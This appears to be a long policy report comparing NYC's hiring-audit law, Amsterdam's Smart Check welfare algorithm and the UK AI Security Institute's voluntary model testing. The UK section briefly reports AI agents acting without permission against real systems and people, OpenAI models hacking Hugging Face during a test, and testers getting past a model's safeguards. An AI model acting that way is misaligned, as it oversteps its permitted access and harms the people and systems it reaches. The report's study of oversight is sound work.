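Some of the audits were close to worthless. The rule allows invented "test data" where real data are too scarce, and at least one audit used scores from a random number generator. Groups will do about equally well on random scores, however biased the software is. One client with no data on applicants' sex assumed that half were women, because that is roughly true of the national population. An auditor told Groves and colleagues that it would be easy to pick only the records that gave "stellar results".

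Better access would solve part of this. Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors should at minimum be able to submit their own inputs and see the outputs, access that Local Law 144 doesn't give them. With that access, an auditor could enter the same CV under two different names without relying on the employer's records.

### The Comptroller's audit

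The New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, audits public bodies across the state. In December 2025 his office published a review of the department's first two years of enforcing Local Law 144. The office judged the enforcement "ineffective", according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The department relied mainly on complaints, and it received extremely few. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 helpline, 75% of their calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells these bias audits and stands to gain from stricter enforcement. The larger problem, which a working helpline would not have solved, is that applicants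 can hardly complain about software they don't know an employer is using.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the way companies posted their results. Nobody has established that all 17 were actual violations, but the difference is too large for a few borderline cases to explain. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

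The department took the 32 names from lists compiled by Cornell and the ACLU. This is a rare case of research directly guiding an agency's work, but it also limited what the department could find. Every company on the lists had published an audit, so the department inspected employers that had at least tried to comply and left out those that had published nothing.

The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first claim is hard to accept because, under this law, a missing report doesn't show whether an employer complied, so an agency that waits for complaints will find little evidence either way.

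The department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to train staff, track complaints properly, monitor the annual audits and consult the technology office. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller's staff had identified. These refusals matter more than the promises because they leave employers that publish nothing at little risk of enforcement.

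### What changed in 2026

By August 2026, the department's web page on automated employment decision tools listed the violations people could report and linked to an online complaint form. It still said the department "will begin enforcement" on 5 July 2023. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in 2025, and the Comptroller's audit described such actions as rare.

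The city has had similar trouble overseeing its own software. A separate audit by DiNapoli found that city agencies lacked "an effective AI governance framework" (City & State, 2023). According to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), a follow-up review found that by April 2026 the city had only partly carried out his recommendations. It had set up a steering committee and begun assessing risks, but still had no complete inventory of its AI tools and no formal process for complaints from the public.

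The council has ordered a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, due by June 2026, to take on this work. City Hall later said it had budgeted for six positions, but it had announced nothing further when Route Fifty published its report. The office will oversee tools used by city agencies, so it won't help someone rejected by a private employer's software.

### Is a flawed first law worth having?

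An auditor interviewed by Groves and colleagues defended Local Law 144 as a "first pancake", which always comes out badly but makes the later ones better. Wright and colleagues partly agree. They think the law may do the most good by making employers pause, measure what their tools do and ask whether they need them. The employer that stopped using its tools in New York is some evidence of this.

Researchers have learned from New York's law. Gerchick and colleagues made ten recommendations for later laws, including a public repository for all audits, a standard format and a ban on overwriting old results. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) offers an audit firm's lessons to other cities and states.

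It is less clear whether legislators have learned from New York's law. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice of its use, according to the employment lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026). A ban on discriminatory results fills the most obvious gap in New York's law, but that doesn't show that Illinois learned from New York's mistakes.

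The defence also has two weaknesses. Civil society groups warned the department about the "substantially assist" loophole in January 2023, six months before enforcement began, so the city could have learned of it before the law failed. And lawmakers can learn from a first law only if it produces evidence, as California's disclosure rules were meant to do. Researchers have learned a good deal from New York's rules about how to write an audit law, but because of null compliance nobody knows whether the audits have reduced discrimination in hiring.

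New York City took up the idea of bias audits and enacted a law, although rulemaking narrowed it. Implementation largely failed, and efforts to correct it have so far produced promises of better procedures but little help for rejected applicants.

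## Amsterdam: a welfare algorithm built on the advice of researchers

In 2019 the public learned that the Dutch government had been using an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Over six years, officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations put families into debt and some into poverty, and in 2021 the government resigned. These figures come from the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw*. Amnesty International (2023) calls the algorithm discriminatory and one of the causes of the scandal, and considers it almost impossible in practice to build such systems without bias.

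Amsterdam's welfare department had once used a crude "Fraud Scorecard" that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors. It thought it could do better, and in 2019 it began designing a replacement called Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch) according to the principles of "responsible AI". Many researchers, think tanks and international bodies recommend this approach, which includes using explainable models, auditing for bias and consulting the public.

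Other governments had done much less. Rotterdam admitted that it had never run code to check whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups too often, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. In New York, employers could avoid a bias audit by deciding that the law did not cover them. Amsterdam's officials wanted to test their software, so the case shows what researchers' advice can achieve when officials are willing to follow it.

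### What Smart Check was for

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to an investigator. The investigator may request bank statements, summon the applicant to city hall or sometimes visit their home unannounced. Payments may be late in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city who used to investigate fraud. Bodaar told the journalists that in such cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

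Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening. Officials wanted it to send fewer people to investigators, be right about a larger share of them, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. They projected that it would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection. The city later estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte, but warned that the figure was rough because existing staff did much of the work. At the projected savings, the system would have recovered its cost in about three months.

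A flag from Smart Check did not lead directly to a rejection. According to *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, one employee would check whether a flagged application deserved an investigation, a second would investigate, and a third would make the final decision.

### The inputs, the model and the training data

Smart Check used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, the number of addresses on file and earlier benefit applications. The developers left out gender, nationality and age. They also tried to avoid proxies, which are inputs that look neutral but reveal something sensitive. For example, a postcode can indicate a person's likely ethnic background.

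Smart Check used an "explainable boosting machine", a model that calculates how much each input raises or lowers a person's risk score and then combines these amounts. It marked applications with a score above 0.56 for investigation. An official can see that an applicant's number of addresses raised the score, and by how much. Many other machine-learning models combine their inputs in ways that even their developers struggle to follow. But this kind of explainability does not show whether having several addresses is a fair reason to suspect someone.

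The model learned from the results of 3,400 past investigations. Sennay Ghebreab, who directs a University of Amsterdam laboratory that the city consulted, warned that a model trained on such records picks up "historic biases". If caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, for example, the model could learn to flag members of that group more often. The city also admitted that its staff had used subjective judgement when labelling which cases were worth investigating.

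The records also covered only people whom the city had investigated. More than half of the cases in the training data were labeled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The model thus learned from a group very different from the people it would later screen. The city also could not tell how many errors caseworkers had missed among the applicants they did not flag, because it had not investigated those applicants.

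### Why one definition of fairness rules out another

Researchers have proposed dozens of mathematical definitions of fairness. Lighthouse Reports applied four of them to the first version of Smart Check. In the table, a wrongful flag is a flag on an application that did not merit investigation, and a blameless applicant is someone who submitted such an application.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Worse off |
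|---|---|---|---|
| Flags as a share of all applicants (statistical parity) | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongful flags as a share of all applicants (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongful flags as a share of blameless applicants (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongful flags as a share of all flags (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

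The same model is therefore biased against foreigners on three measures and against Dutch citizens on the fourth.

Amsterdam chose the false positive share. Officials reasoned that needless investigations do real harm, so each group should bear the same burden of them. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it was mainly about the model's efficiency. There is a good argument for that measure too. If the rate differs between groups, a flag is weaker evidence against members of one group than against members of another.

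An example with invented numbers shows why a city cannot satisfy everyone's idea of fairness. Groups A and B each have 100 applicants. In A, 20 applications merit investigation, and in B, 40 do. A program finds half of these in each group and wrongly flags 10 other people in each. By Amsterdam's definition the program is fair, because 10% of each group are wrongly flagged. But A has 80 blameless applicants and B has only 60, so a blameless person's risk of being flagged is 12.5% in A and 16.7% in B. Flags are also less reliable in A, where half of the 20 are wrong, than in B, where a third of the 30 are.

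Better programming cannot remove the first of these differences, because ten divided by 80 will never equal ten divided by 60. The false positive share and the false positive rate can both be equal across groups only if the groups have the same proportion of blameless people or the program never flags anyone wrongly. A more accurate model can improve several measures at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the problem when it writes that reducing bias on one measure will always increase it on another, though that did happen in Amsterdam.

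Choosing between these measures is a question of values. New York's rules also use one measure, the selection rate, which is listed as statistical parity in the first row of the table. But New York's officials at least adopted their rules after public hearings, whereas Amsterdam's officials chose their measure within the project, before telling the city council about the pilot.

### The first test and the reweighting

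In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the model on about a year's worth of recent applications. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

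The analysts also ran the same test on the city's caseworkers, which few governments do before introducing such a system. The caseworkers were also biased, but in the opposite direction. They wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

To correct the model, the developers used a technique from academic research called reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts in training. They gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones among the cases that had merited investigation, and did the reverse among the cases that had not. This weakened the connection the model had learned between suspicion and the characteristics common among non-Western applicants.

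Reweighting worked on the measure the city had chosen. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same share of wrongful flags. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the developers had corrected only for nationality, so the bias against men remained. The gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. The first version had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and this disparity also grew.

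Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, wrote to officials that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women. If they fixed this, he wrote, it might still discriminate against migrant women in certain postcodes. There are more such combinations than anyone can test, and the groups become too small to measure. He accepted that the city had used "all the tools in the responsible-AI tool kit", but still thought the project was a bad idea.

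### The live pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, although its main purpose was to flag fewer, and it was no better at finding the applications that deserved attention. It was also biased in the opposite direction from the first test. It wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than foreigners, and women 22% more often than men. Lighthouse Reports found that it also wrongly flagged applicants with children more often, which the city said it had not tested for.

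The model flagged too many people because it was trained on a group in which more than half of the cases merited investigation, then applied to a group in which few did. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could have solved this by raising the threshold above 0.56.

The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may be chance. Caseworkers usually flag 7% of applications, which would be about 112 out of 1,600. The model flagged more than that, but the number of wrongful flags in each group, by sex or nationality, may still have been small enough for a 22% difference to arise by chance.

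Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's own research platform, describes the pilot more favourably. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer wrongful flags, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The bias finding is compatible with the journalists' figures, because a difference can appear in the data without being large enough to prove discrimination. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. The two accounts contradict each other on performance, and the journalists' version is more credible because they published their code and the aggregate data behind it.

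European privacy law prevented the city from handing over applicants' records, so the journalists auditing the algorithm sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals. *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this arrangement as the first of its kind that Lighthouse Reports knows of. The method relies on the city's honesty, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. Even so, the audit gave outsiders more than New York's bias auditors usually get.

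Sources also disagree about the dates of the pilot. According to the Pulitzer Center's article, officials set the start for March 2023. The city's Algorithm Register gives April to July, the city's page on Openresearch.amsterdam gives April to August, and Lighthouse Reports gives June to August. April is the most likely start, since both of the city's descriptions give it, and Lighthouse's June date may refer only to the period its journalists analysed.

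The end of the project is clearer. The responsible politician stopped it in late November 2023, and the city council agreed on 17 April 2024. Openresearch.amsterdam gives no year for the council's decision. It dates an earlier step to "February of 2023", before the pilot, which must be a mistake for 2024. Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences' *Slimme Check* (2024) dates that account to July 2024, which is consistent with a council decision that April. *The Limits of Ethical AI* puts the end in autumn 2024, but this contradicts both Lighthouse Reports' own description of its methods and the city's account.

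### The people Smart Check would screen

The city consulted widely while building the model. Its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and Deloitte all approved, but the Participation Council did not. The council was an advisory body of up to 15 members, including welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups.

City staff presented the project to the Participation Council in autumn 2021 and met with it twice more. In March 2022 the Participation Council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It objected to treating age as a sign of fraud and to the lack of transparency and democratic control. It also argued that processing so much personal data was disproportionate, since only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

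This last argument depends on the base rate, or how common fraud is. When something is rare, even a fairly accurate test produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a program screens 1,000 applications, catches 80% of the fraudulent ones and wrongly flags 10% of the honest ones (both rates are invented).

| | Applications | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 30 | 24 |
| Honest | 970 | 97 |
| Total | 1,000 | 121 |

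Only 24 of the 121 flags would be correct, so four out of five people investigated would have done nothing wrong. For even half of the flags to be correct, the program could wrongly flag no more than about 2.5% of honest applicants.

The objection is strong but not decisive. Smart Check was meant to flag applications that merited investigation, and these are more common than fraud because they include honest mistakes. Caseworkers also face the same low base rate. If they flag about 70 of every 1,000 applicants and more than half of the investigations find nothing, over 35 people are already investigated needlessly. The program's wrongful flags should be compared with the caseworkers', and on the journalists' figures, the pilot gave no sign that the program would do better. The privacy argument is separate, because the program would process the data of all 1,000 people whether or not it was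 accurate.

Officials acted on some of this advice, dropping age and several other inputs and taking more care to show that they were handling personal data responsibly. But they did not follow the main recommendation, which was to stop. The Participation Council, which ceased to exist in 2024, could only advise, whereas officials in Taiwan committed to respond to the citizens' deliberation on fraudulent online advertising.

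De Koning thought its members would never have agreed, because there was "too much emotion in that group". A study by researchers in Berlin and Toulouse suggests that benefit recipients elsewhere share their distrust. According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), the researchers asked more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain to choose between a slow human decision on benefits and a faster one by AI with a greater risk of wrongful rejection. Benefit recipients were much more reluctant than other people to choose AI. Non-recipients overestimated recipients' trust in AI, even when the researchers paid them to guess accurately. A right to appeal to a human raised trust only slightly.

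The survey covered decisions about benefits rather than the first screening, and it included no one in the Netherlands. Still, it gives a reason to ask recipients directly instead of assuming that officials or the average voter can speak for them.

### The city council and the alderman

The elected city council heard about the pilot only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start it. By then, staff had been working on Smart Check for years. Elisabeth IJmker, a council member from the Green Party, complained that the council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote. The council was never told exactly what the project cost.

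That spring the city added Smart Check to the public Algorithm Register. The entry shows the limits of this kind of transparency. The city last changed it in September 2025, and it now marks Smart Check as "out of use". It still lists the advantages that officials expected before the pilot, including better accuracy and more equal treatment, but gives none of the pilot's results.

In early November 2023, de Zwart formally recommended ending the project. He argued that it carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown enough benefit to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs (a member of the city's executive), told the council he had decided to stop the pilot. The trial period was over by then, so in practice he was refusing to extend it. De Koning had wanted about twelve more months of testing.

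Groot Wassink's reason was that the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. Two parties on the council, GroenLinks and D66, asked for a technical session on how the model worked and what the evaluation had found. The session took place in March 2024, and the council endorsed his decision in April.

### Success or late rescue?

On a favourable reading, democratic control worked. Officials tried the system on a limited number of applications, kept staff in charge of decisions and measured the results. When the results were poor, a politician who answers to an elected council stopped the project, and the council examined the evidence and agreed. Amsterdam lost roughly half a million euros but ended its experiment within months of the pilot, whereas the national government had wrongly accused parents for six years.

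The less favourable reading is that control came late. The Participation Council had asked the city to stop the project twenty months before the alderman ended it. In the meantime, officials ran a pilot in which residents could face an investigation because of a flawed model. The elected council got a real say only after that pilot. IJmker asked whether the money might have paid for more staff to talk to residents in person.

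When the city stopped Smart Check, it also went back to a manual process that its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had systematically tried to correct.

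There are reasons to hold software to a higher standard than caseworkers. A program applies the same mistake to every applicant, while caseworkers differ from each other and can listen to an explanation. Henk Kroon, who helps welfare recipients in disputes, feared that officials would "hide themselves behind digital walls". These reasons support testing software more strictly, but they don't justify leaving caseworkers untested. The caseworkers also could not meet a standard that required certainty that they do not discriminate. Groot Wassink himself wrote in an undated draft letter to the council, apparently from mid-2024, that the city could not fully prevent bias in handling applications, because every human being has it (City of Amsterdam, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*).

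The council had asked how the city prevented such bias. The draft mentions training and a rule that a second person checks every decision. It does not mention that the Smart Check team had already measured the caseworkers' bias, although a note in an earlier City of Amsterdam draft had suggested referring to the pilot analysis.

The draft contains one good idea, a trial in which investigators would check some randomly chosen people as well as those who had aroused suspicion. Random checks would show how common errors are in each group and whom the caseworkers miss, which neither the old investigations nor Smart Check's training data could reveal. But they would also mean investigating more people who had done nothing wrong. By June 2025 the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the welfare process.

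The favourable reading is right about the software but less convincing about welfare screening as a whole, because the city stopped the biased program and continued with a manual process that was also biased. Smart Check's failure became public because people had measured it closely, and the caseworkers' bias came to light only because the developers needed a baseline for their model.

Better evidence also changed some minds but did not end the dispute. Bodaar, who had hoped to show residents that "we do good and we do fair", said after the pilot that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. A bias test could not have answered that question, because it is about what a welfare office is for.

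### How typical Amsterdam was

Gagua, van der Voort and colleagues (2025) wanted to know why the same responsible AI measure works in one organisation and fails in another. In *Responsible AI Governance in the Public Sector*, they reviewed 21 studies of how public bodies put responsible AI into practice and identified 75 measures, such as audits, staff training, ethics boards, citizens' workshops and tools for explaining models.

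Many of the measures had disappointing results. Audits and impact assessments helped when regulators enforced them and the organisation followed up on the results. Elsewhere they became "symbolic compliance", in which staff produce the documents but change little. Participation gave people a voice "but too often without uptake". Technical measures had unintended effects in 17 cases and intended effects in 11. The most common unintended effect was unfairness.

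Gagua and colleagues offer three explanations for these differences. One is whether a measure becomes part of an organisation's routine. Amsterdam did well on this because its developers knew that the city would cancel the project if they could not correct the bias. In New York, by contrast, an employer can publish a very poor audit result and continue using the software.

Another explanation is the balance of power between technical staff and everyone else. The review describes a "code-level bureaucracy", in which developers settle questions of value when they set a model's parameters. This closely fits Amsterdam, where the city's choice of the false positive share determined what counted as discrimination, while the Participation Council mainly influenced the list of inputs.

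The last explanation is that transparency builds trust only if people can understand the information and use it to challenge a decision. Amsterdam's explainable model and long presentations did not persuade the Participation Council, whose members understood the proposal well enough to reject it. But the city's openness allowed journalists to find problems that its own tests had missed.

The review cannot show how often responsible AI fails in general. Nine of its 21 studies come from Scandinavia, and Gagua and colleagues acknowledge that they often had to infer causes that the original studies did not state clearly. But Amsterdam is harder for supporters of responsible AI to explain than most cases in the review, because its officials had the money, staff and will to follow the advice, and the model still failed.

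Officials took up researchers' advice on how to build Smart Check and implemented most of it, but the elected council enacted nothing before the pilot. Corrections came late and applied only to the software.

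## The United Kingdom: a government institute that tests AI models

While Amsterdam followed researchers' advice on how to build an algorithm, the British government hired researchers to test algorithms built by others. It opened the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for members of Parliament, describes the institute as the first state-sponsored body of its kind.

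The founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, argued that governments needed "sophisticated technical and sociotechnical expertise" of their own. The institute would find out what advanced models could do, and its findings would then inform regulation. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created it, said in News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework."

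In theory, this arrangement avoids two of the usual obstacles. Officials don't need an intermediary to explain research if the researchers are their colleagues, and a government with its own testers doesn't pass rules that nobody can enforce.

### Staff, money and output

The AI Security Institute says on its website that it has a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion. News Times puts the government's total backing at £360 million and describes the institute as larger and better funded than its American counterpart. The EU's AI Office has just over 40 people working on AI safety.

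The AI Security Institute recruited quickly by government standards. In February 2024 it reported that since October it had recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford, taken on 23 new researchers and begun testing models before release. Keeping such people may be harder. Greenberg, in the technology news site DIGIT, quotes Geoffrey Irving as the institute's chief scientist. By October 2026 Irving was giving evidence to MPs as co-founder of another organisation, Resolution, according to the witness list for the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026).

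The institute had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, according to Narayan's written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It also publishes a report on trends in frontier AI and funds outside research on keeping AI systems under control. Some of its most useful output is about its own accidents. In July 2026 it disclosed nineteen events across ten test runs in which AI agents acted without permission against real systems or people, as Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) note in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*.

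### How a test works and who learns the result

A developer agrees to give the institute access to a model before releasing it. The institute's scientists examine whether the model could, for example, help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and whether its safeguards work. They give their findings to the developer, which decides what to do about them.

The public sees only part of the results. When the institute described its approach in 2024, it said it would not certify any model as safe and would hold back findings that were sensitive for commercial or security reasons. techUK (2025), a trade association, says the institute shares findings "appropriately" with groups including policymakers, regulators, companies, international partners and the public. In practice, the institute and the developer have a good deal of say over what is appropriate.

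Test results can also come out after a model's release. In 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found they could get past its safeguards. They published this on 19 November, according to Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025), four weeks after the model went on sale. Their evaluation of OpenAI's o1 appeared thirteen days after that model's full release.

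The institute did better in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, the model whose hacking abilities changed minds in Washington. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access, and published its findings six days after the announcement. Anthropic had not released Mythos to the public, so security teams could read the findings before most potential attackers could use the model.

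### What the findings have changed

The clearest documented effects are on companies' safeguards. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with the British and American institutes. OpenAI wrote that the British testers had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, and that it had fixed some of those weaknesses. Anthropic wrote that one discovery had led it to restructure part of its safeguards. Both accounts come from the companies themselves, and neither describes a cancelled or postponed release.

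At the end of November 2026, the institute's directors also briefed Prime Minister Andy Burnham on the growing risks from AI (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof these methods will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

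Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter on 30 November. The same day he announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to seek an international agreement on AI safety during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. But *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) shows how little he could demand of the companies. He asked them to be transparent and offered the institute's help with independent evaluation.

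The letter was probably only one of the causes. An apparently AI-assisted cyberattack had hit the work and pensions ministry the week before, and Burnham had just spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Still, few researchers in this field have reached a head of government so directly.

It is much harder to find a law, British or foreign, that changed because of something the institute discovered. In Britain, this is because the institute was supposed to inform a regulatory framework for frontier AI, which still does not exist three years later.

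### Access by consent

No British law requires companies to let the institute test their models, and the institute cannot delay a release. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, states that the institute "is not a regulator". The committee adds that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety.

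Companies had promised access at a summit in November 2023. By the following year, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, another committee of MPs had reported that the institute could not get some developers' models before release. The committee wanted the government to name the developers that had refused.

A more serious interruption came in September 2026, when Anthropic declined to submit its latest model, Mythos 5.1, to the institute. This raised fears in Britain that only Washington would get to review frontier AI (Ruberry, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, 2026). Two weeks later, *Politico* reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. "Because they're American companies", an American official explained (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security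 Institute tests*, 2026). Anthropic had announced that Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain American organisations.

The Trump administration dropped the request within weeks, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the *Telegraph*. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament that the government had been working with the companies and the United States "to retain access". His statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), names one model then being tested, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The institute evidently regained access to Anthropic's models too, since in December it published results from tests of a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2.

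The institute lost access because of a foreign government's decision, and nothing suggests that Anthropic was trying to hide a bad result. The institute regained access through diplomacy. A voluntary system therefore depends on the goodwill of both the developer and its government.

### What METR could see and what it could publish

Private evaluators also depend on companies' consent. METR, a non-profit research organisation in California, tests frontier models and reviews what companies claim about them. In autumn 2026 it published two reviews of Anthropic that relied on material from inside the company.

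In October METR examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of the company's safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

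METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could speed up other developers.

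This reason is respectable because a detailed account of how AI speeds up AI research could help competitors do the same, and people who worry about the pace of development should hesitate to publish one. A company that only wanted to protect its trade secrets would give the same reason, and outsiders cannot tell which motive is real. But the reason justifies keeping the evidence from rivals, not from governments. California already receives some companies' risk summaries in confidence, and a regulator could read METR's evidence on the same terms.

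METR did not go easy on Anthropic, even though it needs the company's invitation to return. It also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. The weakness of the arrangement is that Anthropic could decline next time. Even when it agrees, the public has to take METR's conclusions largely on trust.

### The bill that hasn't arrived

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The new government made a similar commitment that July. According to press reports cited in the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, the planned bill would have made companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and given the government's AI testing institute more independence from ministers.

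By October 2026 the government had introduced no such bill, as Rough reports. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly about illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used this power either.

Ministers' statements have changed more than the law. In April 2026 Narayan told Parliament that Britain preferred to regulate nearly all AI where people use it, so that a medical regulator, for example, deals with AI in hospitals (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). By September the minister was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", in a letter to the business committee (Narayan, 2026). In October the government's position was "We will legislate wherever necessary". But the prime minister's announcement on 30 November mentioned no bill on frontier models, only the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which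 covers essential services such as energy and water. Ministers are considering whether to strengthen that bill so that organisations identify and report near misses involving AI.

Regulating AI at the point of use makes sense for most products, provided that regulators can do it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found the law "patchy and confused", with no single body coordinating the many regulators. Regulation at the point of use also does little about harm that a model causes before anyone is using it. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face during an internal test, when there was no user, such as a hospital or bank, for a regulator to inspect. In September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough after that incident (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*,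 2026).

Onwurah's letter also raised a conflict of interest. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it on AI. Others have made similar moves. Sunak took advisory roles at Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025, and his former chief of staff, Lord Booth-Smith, appeared as Anthropic's witness before the business committee in October.

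These connections give companies good access to government, but they don't show that any company stopped the bill, and Anthropic supported California's law. The government may have held back for its own reasons, since the human rights committee found that the government had focused on AI's benefits for economic growth.

### Should access stay voluntary?

The best argument for voluntary access is that it produced results while legislators were still deciding what to do. The institute was testing models within months of opening, whereas the European Commission could not enforce its rules for such models until August 2026. Companies may also be more candid with scientists who cannot fine them. An engineer can show a tester a half-finished safeguard and ask what is wrong with it, but would probably have to consult a lawyer before showing it to a regulator. Voluntary access may help with recruitment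 too, because some researchers who would join a laboratory would not want to become inspectors.

Brookings made a related case for the American institute, arguing that voluntary tests by recognised experts help companies find out whether their models are secure and give customers a reason to trust them. It noted that NIST has run voluntary tests of face-recognition programs since 2017. The comparison is imperfect, because a vendor can use a good ranking to sell an accurate program, but a company gains much less from an official finding that its model is unusually good at hacking. Brookings also wanted Congress to make the institute permanent by law, so it saw no conflict between keeping the tests voluntary and giving the institute a legal basis.

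Supporters of statutory powers answer that the system works only while everyone involved chooses to cooperate. The business committee listed ten gaps in Britain's framework, including no legal right to examine models, no duty to report incidents and no power to stop a release. It argued that a government accountable to Parliament must decide which risks society should accept. At present, AI companies decide whether to take the risks that the institute describes.

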